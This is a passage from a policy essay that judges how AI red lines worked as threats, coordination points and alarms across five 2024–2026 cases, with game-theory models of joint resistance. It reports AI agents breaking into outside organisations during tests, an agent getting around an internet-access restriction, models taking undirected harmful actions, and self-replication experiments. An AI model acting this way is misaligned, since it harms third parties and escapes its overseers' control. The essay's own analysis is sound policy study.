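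Manheim's fear about the chemical attack seems exaggerated, at least where belief is concerned. Suppose years of ignored crossings had lowered the probability a voter gives to the claim that AI helps people kill on a large scale to 0.1, and that such an attack is 50 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The attack would raise her probability to 0.85. At that level the legislator would call for a law even if she expected no support. The deaths are evidence of the danger whether or not anybody drew a line beforehand. His worry is more convincing for crossings that hurt nobody, because people then depend on the line to recognize that something has gone wrong while there is still time to prevent deaths.

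## AI lines reached in 2025 and 2026, judged by the three functions

Between December 2024 and November 2026, AI systems reached, or seemed to reach, at least five limits. None came with a threat like the five governments' exclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic had set three of the limits for themselves, and they had mostly promised better protection. A crossing can therefore count as answered here even though nobody was punished.

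### Self-replication

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 wanted no AI system to copy itself without explicit human approval. They had no power to punish anyone and announced no response to a violation. That December, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They had given two freely downloadable models, from Meta and Alibaba, tools to run commands on a computer and instructed them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. In a 2025 follow-up, the group reported success with 11 of 32 systems, some small enough to run on a personal computer.

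The models could copy themselves, so they had reached a capability line. But the Beijing scientists had drawn a behaviour line, which forbade copying without approval, and the models did not cross it because Pan's team had asked for the copies. The experiment also left out much of what would make self-replication dangerous, since the models did not have to steal their own files, pay for a server or hide from anyone who wanted to shut them down.

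In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a broader test that splits replication into parts such as renting computing power, extracting a model's files and keeping a copy running. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 when the Institute used the hardest versions. Models had trouble with identity checks and keeping copies running. The researchers concluded that no current model posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that models were improving quickly. By the end of the year the Institute put the success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023.

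A model's success rate on individual steps can be misleading about its success on the whole task. If the steps are independent, a model with a 60% chance at each of five necessary steps will complete all five only about 8% of the time, while one with a 90% chance at each will do so about 59% of the time. A model could therefore look harmless for years and then become able to replicate after a fairly ordinary improvement.

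No government or developer announced a halt after Pan's paper, and people could still download both models. In April 2025 OpenAI listed autonomous replication among the risks it would study, rather than those for which it sets binding thresholds. Whether the models crossed the line is disputed, but if they did, the crossing went unanswered. The lack of response can't have weakened deterrence much, because nobody had threatened Meta or Alibaba. There is also no sign that either company had been holding back because it expected the other to. Pan's team were mainly trying to sound an alarm, and the dispute over what counts as replication made it easier to ignore.

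### OpenAI's "High" rating for biology and chemistry

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer to carry out tasks such as booking travel. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product rated "High" for biological risk. Under OpenAI's framework, a model gets that rating if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological or chemical harm. OpenAI promises to respond with stronger safeguards against misuse and tighter security, after which it may release the model.

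OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the product had crossed the threshold but activated the safeguards as a precaution. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, the new system performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. The change in rating may therefore reflect how much doubt OpenAI was willing to accept as much as what the system could do. The same commentary points out that OpenAI was for the first time relying on its safeguards to show that a system was safe, and could no longer rely on the system being too weak to do harm.

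By its own standard, OpenAI answered the crossing before anyone had proved that it had happened. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praised this as a model for other developers. OpenAI treated its next flagship, GPT-5, the same way at release, using almost the same wording.

The rating did not deter OpenAI from building or selling the model, and OpenAI had never meant it to. A response that costs the company little is credible but gives it little reason to hold back. If safeguards cost 100 million dollars and the product earns 2 billion, *c* is far smaller than *b* in the earlier inequality, and the company will cross even if the response is certain. The safeguards may still provide deterrence by denial against somebody else, since a would-be poisoner who expects the model to refuse and the company to close the account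 has less reason to try.

The rating gave developers something to coordinate on, but it did not mark a point where they would stop. Two months earlier, Anthropic had activated stronger protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. Neither company had proof, and both released their models with extra safeguards. That looks like the beginning of a shared practice for releasing risky models, but it does not show that either company would have refrained from crossing the line if the other had.

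The warning reached the public within a week, in Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). But a precautionary rating is weaker evidence of danger than one based on proof. Suppose OpenAI would rate as High 90% of the models that could really help a novice and, out of caution, 40% of those that could not. A voter who thought the danger 20% likely would raise her estimate to 36% on hearing of the rating. If OpenAI waited for strong evidence, it might rate as High only 60% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. The same news would then raise her estimate to 75%. Waiting would make the alarm more informative, but OpenAI would release 40% of the dangerous models without the extra safeguards. For a company whose main purpose is to prevent misuse, it seems reasonable to accept the less informative alarm.

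### OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity

OpenAI's framework has one level above High, called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Critical also requires more of OpenAI, which must have safeguards while it is still developing such a model. The 2025 version of the framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that were good enough for that level.

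On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

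OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, since it paused, strengthened its controls and restricted the release. A critic can answer that the company wrote the standard, judged that it had met it, and was rewriting the framework at the time. Both accounts are accurate, so the crossing is best called partly answered. OpenAI made sacrifices to respond, but outsiders could do little to check whether the response was enough. People who took "critical" to mean that the model would stay in the laboratory would call the crossing unanswered.

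Reaching this level disrupted OpenAI's business more than reaching High had. OpenAI delayed some work and gave up some sales by restricting the model. A company that expects such disruption has a reason to consider the threshold before it trains a model, so the line may have mildly deterred OpenAI itself. But it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the threshold, because OpenAI was also dealing with the consequences of a break-in by its own agents.

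Coordination is harder because OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical. A rival that sees OpenAI selling a Critical model has no further OpenAI line at which to expect it to stop. The alarm may also be less effective a second time, because a voter who hears after September that a model is "critical" has one precedent, in which the model went on sale within days.

### Agents that reached outside systems

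In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably been responsible. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that since April its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and it reported a fourth incident in September. According to Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху*, by the time Anthropic offered shares to the public that autumn, it was telling investors that four of its models had gone online and broken into other people's sites, and that one had read a user's personal information.

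No government or company had announced in advance what would follow such an event. Volker Türk's remark that an AI that escapes its testing environment is "too powerful" came in September, after the incidents. But breaking into computers is a crime in most countries, and a company whose employees had done it on purpose would expect a police investigation. The question is therefore whether the commonly expected response came.

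The developers imposed most of the immediate consequences on themselves. OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, another of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and later shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

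Officials did less. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating the leading AI companies. According to Axios, the FTC had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so its inquiry can't simply count as a response. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

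The response was partial, because the companies lost time but no authority had penalized them by the time of the accord.

#### Can anyone deter an accident?

The pauses may make another accident less likely, even though neither company intended its agents to attack anybody, because they give developers a financial reason to prevent accidents. Suppose better containment costs a developer 100 million dollars and lowers the chance of an incident in the next year from 10% to 2%. The containment is worth buying if an incident would cost the developer more than 1.25 billion dollars, since 8% of that is 100 million. A long pause in training can easily cost a leading developer that much.

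However, a self-imposed pause deters less reliably than a fine, because the company can shorten the pause once its rivals start to catch up. If it expects to do so, it will estimate *c* at less than 1.25 billion and skip the containment. The September incident shows that the first pause did not solve the problem, but OpenAI might have had several more incidents without it.

#### A call to slow down without a place to stop

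On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies must "slow the pace" at which they improve AI (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* presents the appeal as a response to the break-ins. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported it, but Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

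In the assurance game, support from three rivals should make each developer think the others are more likely to hold back. But the developers agreed only that they should slow down, and they set no stopping point like the river on the map of Schelling's commanders. One company could think that delaying a product for a week is enough, and another could disagree.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its share offering in October and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it, as Amodei had promised, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. On 9 November Anthropic released two new versions of its strongest model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan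 site. None of these releases broke Amodei's proposal, because it set no limit on them.

The incidents worked better as an alarm, at least among people who already followed AI. Within three months the heads of competing companies had called for restraint, a senator and a regulator had opened inquiries, and the President had signed an accord, though he opposed a slowdown. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus. The first of the 88 risk factors, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, is that the company's models have taken "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". Because the incidents had victims, people could see that something had gone wrong without a red line.

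### Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic's line for AI research has the longest history of the five. In early 2026 its policy set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic promised that it would then maintain the level of security it already applied to its best models, and publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals.

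#### Sixteen answers

Anthropic could easily rule out a crossing only if a model scored below certain levels, and Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them when it was released in February. The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions. In the model's system card, a public report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research job. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be confident of this.

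Anthropic reached the figure of 0 out of 16 after following up with some of the employees. At first, 11 thought it unlikely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection. It may have been right about each of them, but re-interviewing only the people whose answers imply danger can lower the count and cannot raise it.

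METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument that spring and found the survey inadequate in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five had never directly answered the question. Employees could tell from the title and wording that the aim was to rule the threshold in or out, and they were asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". The most reassuring answer they could give was that a replacement was less than 50% likely, so sixteen people who each thought it 45% likely would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it impossible.

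METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Mowshowitz similarly thought, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Anthropic had been right to release the model, but that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not reach the right answer for a stronger one.

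Whether Opus 4.6 crossed the line was disputed, but this mattered less because Anthropic gave most of the response anyway. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage, to the standard that AI R&D-4 required, for every model stronger than its predecessor, so that it would not have to depend on such difficult judgements. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. OpenAI had dealt with its doubts about biology in much the same way.

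#### The line moves

The threshold in Anthropic's rewritten policy, which took effect later that month, concerned how much AI was speeding up progress in AI. Anthropic clarified the definition in April, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update. As Zinner describes the current version, a model crosses the line if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also crosses it if it makes two years' worth of its normal progress in one year and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

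The changes loosened one part of the threshold, since replacing the entire research staff is harder than replacing a junior researcher. They made the second part stricter in one respect, because AI can double the pace of research while people still choose its direction, a possibility METR had criticised the February argument for overlooking. It would therefore be unfair to say the changes simply moved the line out of a model's way, but they do make the line hard for outsiders to follow. A voter who in November still thought the line was a model's ability to replace a junior researcher would have been watching for the wrong event.

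#### From denial to declaration

In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, so it had not reached the threshold. It invited METR to check, and METR spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data before publishing two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the line. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the line had not been crossed at that point.

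Later data pointed further in the same direction. METR estimated that since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

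No one can tell whether a company is at 1.8 or 2.2, since both figures lie well inside METR's interval. MIRI saw the same weakness in Hendrycks's line at automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate worry about a race, but the redactions prevent rivals and the public from checking for themselves whether the company has crossed its line.

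Anthropic's filings with the American stock market regulator changed within about two weeks. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. People could learn that Anthropic had reached one of the most important lines in AI only from a prospectus of nearly 440 pages or from press coverage of it.

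Anthropic's plan to sell shares worth tens of billions of dollars may nevertheless have made the disclosure more reliable, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. This resembles Schelling's point that a corporation can make believable promises because others can take it to court. Here, though, the law gave Anthropic a reason to tell the truth about the crossing but no reason to stop.

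#### What Anthropic did next

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in its AI development and use AI to search the records for threats from people or the models. It also plans more ambitious work on security and more systematic tests of whether its models are pursuing the wrong goals. When it declared the crossing, it was still "evaluating the implications".

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment with human intentions. He said that no incident had triggered the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and it now bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on later models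 for 14 days, except for safety work.

Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were 13 weeks ahead, a six-week delay would lose it nearly half its lead. That is a lot for a company to give up alone. The delay also goes beyond the safeguards the policy had promised, and further than Mowshowitz had expected from the October prospectus.

The 14-day rule is weaker. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so they came perhaps five or six weeks apart. If new models continue at that rate, each can join the research after two weeks, three or four weeks before the next one is finished. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is longer than the gap between models, so researchers would always be working with a model at least one generation old. That would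 slow the cycle far more, but Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait voluntarily.

These waiting periods give rivals a number to copy, which September's appeal did not. But "60 to 90 days" is a range, so a developer doing the minimum could wait 60 days while another waits 90. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, added in December that a speed limit would need some means of verification.

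Some people distrust the proposal. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would be able to switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. He also thought the rules would favour companies that could afford large legal teams. Anthropic's position also invites suspicion because the company has called for restraint while borrowing and building for growth. Its filing of 10 November disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, Observer reports. Its rivals know that a company with such bills will find a long pause hard to afford.

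Anthropic has partly answered the November crossing by delaying a model and limiting the use of new ones, but many of the protections in its policy are still plans. The line did not deter the company from reaching it, and no rival had agreed to match the delay by early December. The line was more successful as an alarm, with outside help. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) had reported in June that the company wanted AI developers to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. According to both Mowshowitz and Rodriguez, it was METR's report that led many experts to expect self-improving AI sooner. METR supplied evidence from outside the company, which the survey of 16 employees could not do, but it did not decide where the line should be.

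### Did the public become more worried?

Inquiries and essays show that politicians and executives heard the alarm. To find out whether voters did, pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question shortly before and after a crossing.

The closest evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, which for several years has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. The last two polls fall on either side of the self-replication claim. With about 5,000 people in each, a difference of one point could easily be chance. The claim therefore had no visible effect on this measure, as one would expect if few people had heard of it.

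The large rise in public concern came in 2023, when millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time and the heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction. No developer had declared that a model had crossed a red line, so concern can evidently grow a great deal without a declared crossing, as Grace's account of gradual persuasion would predict.

No such pair of polls seems to be available for the break-ins of 2026, so nobody can say whether the incidents alarmed the wider public. The polls would need to be fairly large. If two polls of 1,000 people each find about half the public worried, the difference between them has a margin of error of more than four percentage points, so a rise in worry of one adult in thirty would probably go undetected. With 5,000 people in each poll, the margin falls to about two points, which is small enough to detect that rise.

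Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because in the same months people heard about job losses, new models and huge share offerings. Pollsters could better isolate the effect of the break-ins by describing them to a random half of the sample and then asking everyone the same questions. They should also ask whether people expect others to support new laws, because worried voters may keep quiet if they think they are alone.

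### What five cases cannot show

These cases are famous because somebody reached the line. If a company decided in 2025 not to train a model because it would have crossed a threshold, it probably told nobody. Suppose developers approached twenty lines and stopped at fifteen. The lines would have worked three times out of four, but anyone who studied only the other five would conclude that red lines never deter.

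Five cases is also a very small sample. Even if a certain kind of line stopped developers 45% of the time, five independent cases would all be failures about 5% of the time. These cases are far from independent, since two companies account for four of them and three overlapped in the second half of 2026. Amodei's essay, OpenAI's pauses and the declaration in Anthropic's prospectus may each have had several causes among these events.

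The greatest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison. OpenAI might have added the same safeguards to ChatGPT Agent if it had never published a framework, simply to avoid lawsuits. Anthropic might have delayed its next model without having declared a crossing. Researchers could learn more about what the lines contributed by comparing these companies with developers that had built similar models without announcing thresholds, and checking who delayed, who tested and who told the public. This comparison would not be conclusive, since companies that publish thresholds may be more cautious to begin with, but it would be better evidence than the existing record, which covers only companies that had lines and reached them.

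The judgements in the table are therefore about what happened after each crossing. They are not estimates of what the line caused.

| Case | Was it answered? | Deterrence | Coordination | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication claim, December 2024 | Disputed; unanswered if it was a crossing | Nobody had made a threat | No sign that developers relied on the line | Weak; no visible change in Pew's polls |
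| OpenAI's High rating in biology and chemistry, July 2025 | Answered with safeguards | None for the developer; possibly some for people planning misuse | Anthropic had taken similar precautions, but neither company stopped | Reached the press, though a precautionary rating is weak evidence |
| OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, August to September 2026 | Partly answered, with a pause and a restricted release | Perhaps mild, since the level delayed work and limited sales | No higher level at which to stop | May have taught people that "critical" models still go on sale |
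| Agents reaching outside systems, mid-2026 | Partly answered, mostly by the developers | Pauses gave developers a reason to be careful, but another incident followed | Rivals endorsed a slowdown without a stopping place | Strong among executives and officials; unknown among the public |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, February 2026 | Disputed, but Anthropic gave most of the response | Little, because the response cost little | None visible | Weak, and confined mainly to specialists |
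| Anthropic's revised threshold, November 2026 | Partly answered so far | Did not keep Anthropic from reaching it | Anthropic delayed a model alone | Strong among experts, largely because of METR |

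## How the three functions help and hinder each other on one line

In the five AI cases, a line that did one job well often did another badly. Anthropic's revised threshold, for instance, alarmed experts but did not keep the company from reaching it. But deterrence and coordination can also fail together. A threat that several governments must carry out jointly, such as exclusion from five markets, fails when they stop expecting each other to act, and a shared stopping place depends on the same kind of belief.

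### Threats that need several parties

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats officials' respect for citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens. Citizens can restrain a ruler only by resisting together, so they must agree on which acts count as transgressions, and each must expect the others to resist. If they do, respecting the limits is in the ruler's own interest.

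*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) describes a version with one ruler and two citizens. When the ruler robs a citizen, the citizen loses 6 units and the ruler gains 3, because half of the loot is wasted. The robbery fails if both citizens resist, but anyone who resists loses units whether or not the resistance succeeds. The ruler can also rob only one citizen and give the other 1 of the 3 units gained. In a single round, the favoured citizen has no selfish reason to resist, so the victim doesn't resist either.

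If the game continues indefinitely, the citizens can protect each other with a strict rule. Each resists every transgression as long as the other has always done so, but stops resisting permanently once the other fails to resist one. The ruler knows this, so he leaves them alone until one of them has failed to resist, and then robs both in every round.

Suppose resisting costs 1. A favoured citizen who resists also forgoes her bribe of 1, so she is 2 worse off in that round. If she stays quiet, she loses 6 in every later round. Let δ (the Greek letter delta) be what a unit in the next round is worth to her compared with a unit now. She should resist if

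6δ / (1 − δ) > 2,

which means that δ must exceed 1/4, the figure Cason and Mui give. Even quite impatient citizens can therefore deter the ruler.

Suppose she lets one transgression pass anyway, perhaps because she misjudges it. Under the rule, the other citizen never resists again. Resisting alone would leave the first citizen worse off by 1 and achieve nothing, so she gives up too, and the ruler robs both from then on. He is no stronger than before, and both citizens still want the same things. They have only stopped expecting to act together, but their threat consisted entirely of that expectation.

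The five governments are in the position of the citizens in Weingast's model. When the governments decided independently in an earlier example, the company expected a joint response only about 3% of the time, so an unanswered crossing could do little damage to the threat's credibility. In Weingast's model, a joint threat can be credible from the start because each party acts expecting the others to act too. Since the threat depends on that expectation, one unanswered crossing can damage its credibility far more.

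The governments could make their threat more reliable by not requiring unanimity. If each is 75% likely to act and all five must, exclusion happens only 24% of the time, which is too rare to deter the company. If any three can go ahead without the others, the chance that at least three act is about 90%. Exclusion from three equal markets would cost the company 24 billion dollars, instead of 40 billion for all five. With an 80% chance of detection, its expected loss would still be at least 17 billion, more than the 10 billion it would gain.

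#### What happens when people play the game

Cason and Mui had students play the game for money, and the rulers usually robbed the citizens without being stopped. Rulers transgressed 92.5% of the time in the later rounds when the groups changed every round and the citizens could not communicate. Keeping the same three people together for 50 rounds lowered this to 67.4%. It fell below 45% when the citizens could also send each other private, nonbinding messages about whether they meant to resist.

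The favoured citizen's message mattered most. The two citizens resisted together at most 4% of the time when she did not say she would resist, and between 48% and 70% of the time when both said they would. These messages also guided the citizens better than their record of past resistance did. An unanswered crossing is therefore probably less final than the strict rule implies, provided the governments quickly tell each other what they will do about the next one. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, found much the same behaviour when a group made each decision, which makes the results slightly more relevant to governments.

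Rulers soon learned to divide the citizens. Early attempts to rob both mostly failed, and after the first ten rounds more than 95% of transgressions had a single victim. A company could similarly divide the five governments by offering one of them a new data centre. Rulers also took revenge on citizens who resisted. In nine of the games that rulers went on to dominate, only the favoured citizen resisted in the first round, and in eight of those the ruler then made her the victim. When the experimenters hid which citizen had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

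Governments could copy this by voting in secret on an exclusion, so the company would not know whose data centre to cancel. But a government that votes in secret does not stake its reputation on the outcome, so outsiders have one less reason to believe the threat.

Parties who punish without a central authority also need to agree on what deserves punishment. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that this requires a shared scheme for classifying acts and an institution that can state what the scheme contains. They expect this to work only if the institution has qualities such as clarity, stability and openness. Suppose the company's model copied itself using a password that the testers had left exposed. If two governments might say this doesn't count, the other three can't be sure they won't be acting alone, even if they are certain that it does count.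 A vague condition therefore weakens a joint threat both by giving each government an excuse not to act and by making it unsure whether the others will.

One country could carry out some threats by itself, such as those meant to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gave the highest importance to a national strategy for this kind of deterrence. But a government that wants to close most of the world's markets to a company, or halt development everywhere, will usually need partners.

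### How the loss of one function spreads

An alarm can strengthen a threat by creating a demand for action. In *The political power of civil society*, Desierto and Koyama model citizens who cannot depose a ruler themselves but whose discontent makes governing harder. If it becomes hard enough, political insiders defect to the opposition. Groups that include both politicians and ordinary citizens are the most effective at achieving reform. On this account, worried voters could do more to make a response likely if they belonged to the same organisations as some of the legislators who would have to vote for it.

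Suppose the five governments respond to a crossing 20% of the time when voters are calm and 60% of the time when they are alarmed. If a crossing alarms voters with probability *v*, the overall chance of a response is

0.2 + 0.4*v*.

In the earlier example, the company obeyed the line if it put this chance above 0.3125, so *v* must exceed about 0.28. The company may then hold back because it fears an outcry, even if it thinks the ministers would rather do nothing.

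The same link can also weaken deterrence. If silence after one crossing reassures trusting voters and lowers *v* to 0.2 for the next one, the chance of a response falls to 0.28 and the line no longer deters. Suspicious voters may instead press harder for a response.

Once the threat has gone, rivals can still keep to a shared stopping place if they are in the assurance game, but not if they are in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the earlier payoffs, a developer gets 5 for continuing alone, 4 if both stop and 2 if both continue. Suppose governments can fine a developer 3 for continuing, and developers expect them to do so half the time. The expected fine is then 1.5, so a developer does best to stop if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. If one unanswered crossing lowers the expected chance of a fine from 0.5 to 0.18, as in the firm-or-soft model, the expected fine falls to 0.54. Continuing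 is then better even for a developer that is certain its rival will stop.

Rivals who have all crossed also have less reason to punish anyone. A government whose own leading company sells self-copying models cannot easily exclude a foreign company for doing the same, because it would have to punish its own company or explain why it hadn't. Nuclear weapons are an important exception. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in effect let five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them while forbidding other members to acquire any, and the United States, one of the five, has been among the keenest to punish newcomers. The leading AI powers might similarly threaten latecomers. That would preserve some deterrence, but the leaders themselves could no longer use the line as a place to stop.

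### Why one line serves the functions badly

A red line marks a point in AI development, and the best point for one function may be useless for another. Suppose that in 24 months a model will be able to copy itself and evade attempts to shut it down, and that a law to prevent this takes 18 months to pass. A warning would have to come within six months for the law to pass in time. By then, a model might have rented a server by itself for the first time. No minister would cut off hospitals' access to AI over that, so a threat to do so would not be credible.

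Suppose the governments would act only once a model had copied itself from start to finish in a test, which will happen in month 18. A threat to act at that point is credible, but a warning then leaves only six months to pass the law. Drawing the line at month 12 would still leave legislators too little time, and ministers would not yet be willing to act.

A line where rivals all agree to stop has to be conspicuous and burden them about equally, and neither property has much to do with timing. A public release is easy to see, but a ban on releasing self-copying models would burden a company that depends on selling them far more than one that keeps its best models for its own research. A ban on using such models in research would shift the burden to the second company and be much harder for outsiders to check.

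The functions also call for different wording. A modest figure, such as a rise in yearly risk from 1% to 5%, helps a warning stay credible after a year without disaster, but a minister who wants an excuse to do nothing can also quote it. Occasionally punishing a small trespass without warning, as Schelling suggested, may discourage probing, but rivals who want to stop together need to know exactly where to stop.

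### A separate line for the warning

One remedy is to announce two lines. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, argue that AI's capability and safety should improve at roughly the same rate, which would trace a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Their red lines occupy the region where capability is so far ahead of safety that the results could be catastrophic and irreversible. An earlier "yellow line" signals that a system is approaching this danger. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would have to meet stricter assurance standards.

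This largely solves the timing problem. In the example, the yellow line could go at month 6 and the red line at month 18. Stricter testing is also a small enough burden for people to believe that it will happen. But the red line still has to both deter and coordinate, and the graph makes it hard for rivals to coordinate on that line. Whether a model falls in the red region depends on its safety as well as its capabilities, so each developer can claim that its own safeguards keep its model out. Yang and colleagues recognise that scientists would first have to agree on where the thresholds lie.

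OpenAI's High and Critical levels are also tiers, but they mark two degrees of precaution, and OpenAI has not said it will always stay below either one.

A sceptic can object that audiences hear every published line as a threat, whatever its colour. If governments announce a yellow line and a model crosses it without visible consequences, people may conclude that the red line will not be enforced either. The firm-or-soft model partly supports this objection. Suppose firm governments carry out the stricter tests 90% of the time and soft ones 60% of the time, since the tests are easy to carry out. If people initially think the governments are equally likely to be firm or soft, testing the model raises the expected chance that they will enforce the red line from 0.5 to 0.58. Skipping the tests lowers it to 0.26, which is too low to deter. Adding a warning line to take pressure off the red line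 can therefore weaken the red line's deterrent effect.

However, the broken promise to test caused the damage in this calculation. Governments can avoid it by promising only what they will certainly do, such as publishing the result within a week and holding a debate in parliament. They could also leave the warning to a scientific body with no power to punish. Few people would expect scientists to close a market, or think less of them if it stayed open.

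The objection is harder to answer when the same company or government issues both lines, or gives its warning a name such as "critical". Some readers will expect a halt even if the terms don't promise one, and that expectation is enough to make a crossing without a halt count as unanswered. "Red line" is a bad name for a warning, because people will take it to mean that nobody may cross.

### What it would take to restore each function

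To restore a threat, the issuer has to do something it would not do if it meant to back down. Companies can't judge a government's resolve from a stern speech, because a government that meant to back down could make one too. Carrying out the exclusion after the next crossing would convince them. The governments could also act sooner, by paying for hospitals to install a second supplier's models. Governments would probably spend this money only if they were seriously considering an exclusion, and having the second supplier in place would make the exclusion easier to carry out.

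If the threat was joint, the governments must also convince each other, which usually takes an agreement. Econlib quotes Weingast as writing that enforcing a constitution requires "the construction of a focal solution, typically through a pact". Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, observes that constitutions often come out of crises, and one of his main examples is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Many Tories had gone along with the Crown's attacks on their Whig opponents, and they joined the Whigs against James II only when he threatened Tory positions as well. The Declaration of Rights then listed acts that no monarch could commit. The English had left several earlier transgressions unanswered, so a failure to resist together need not be permanent, though they recovered only after the king had given both parties a reason to act.

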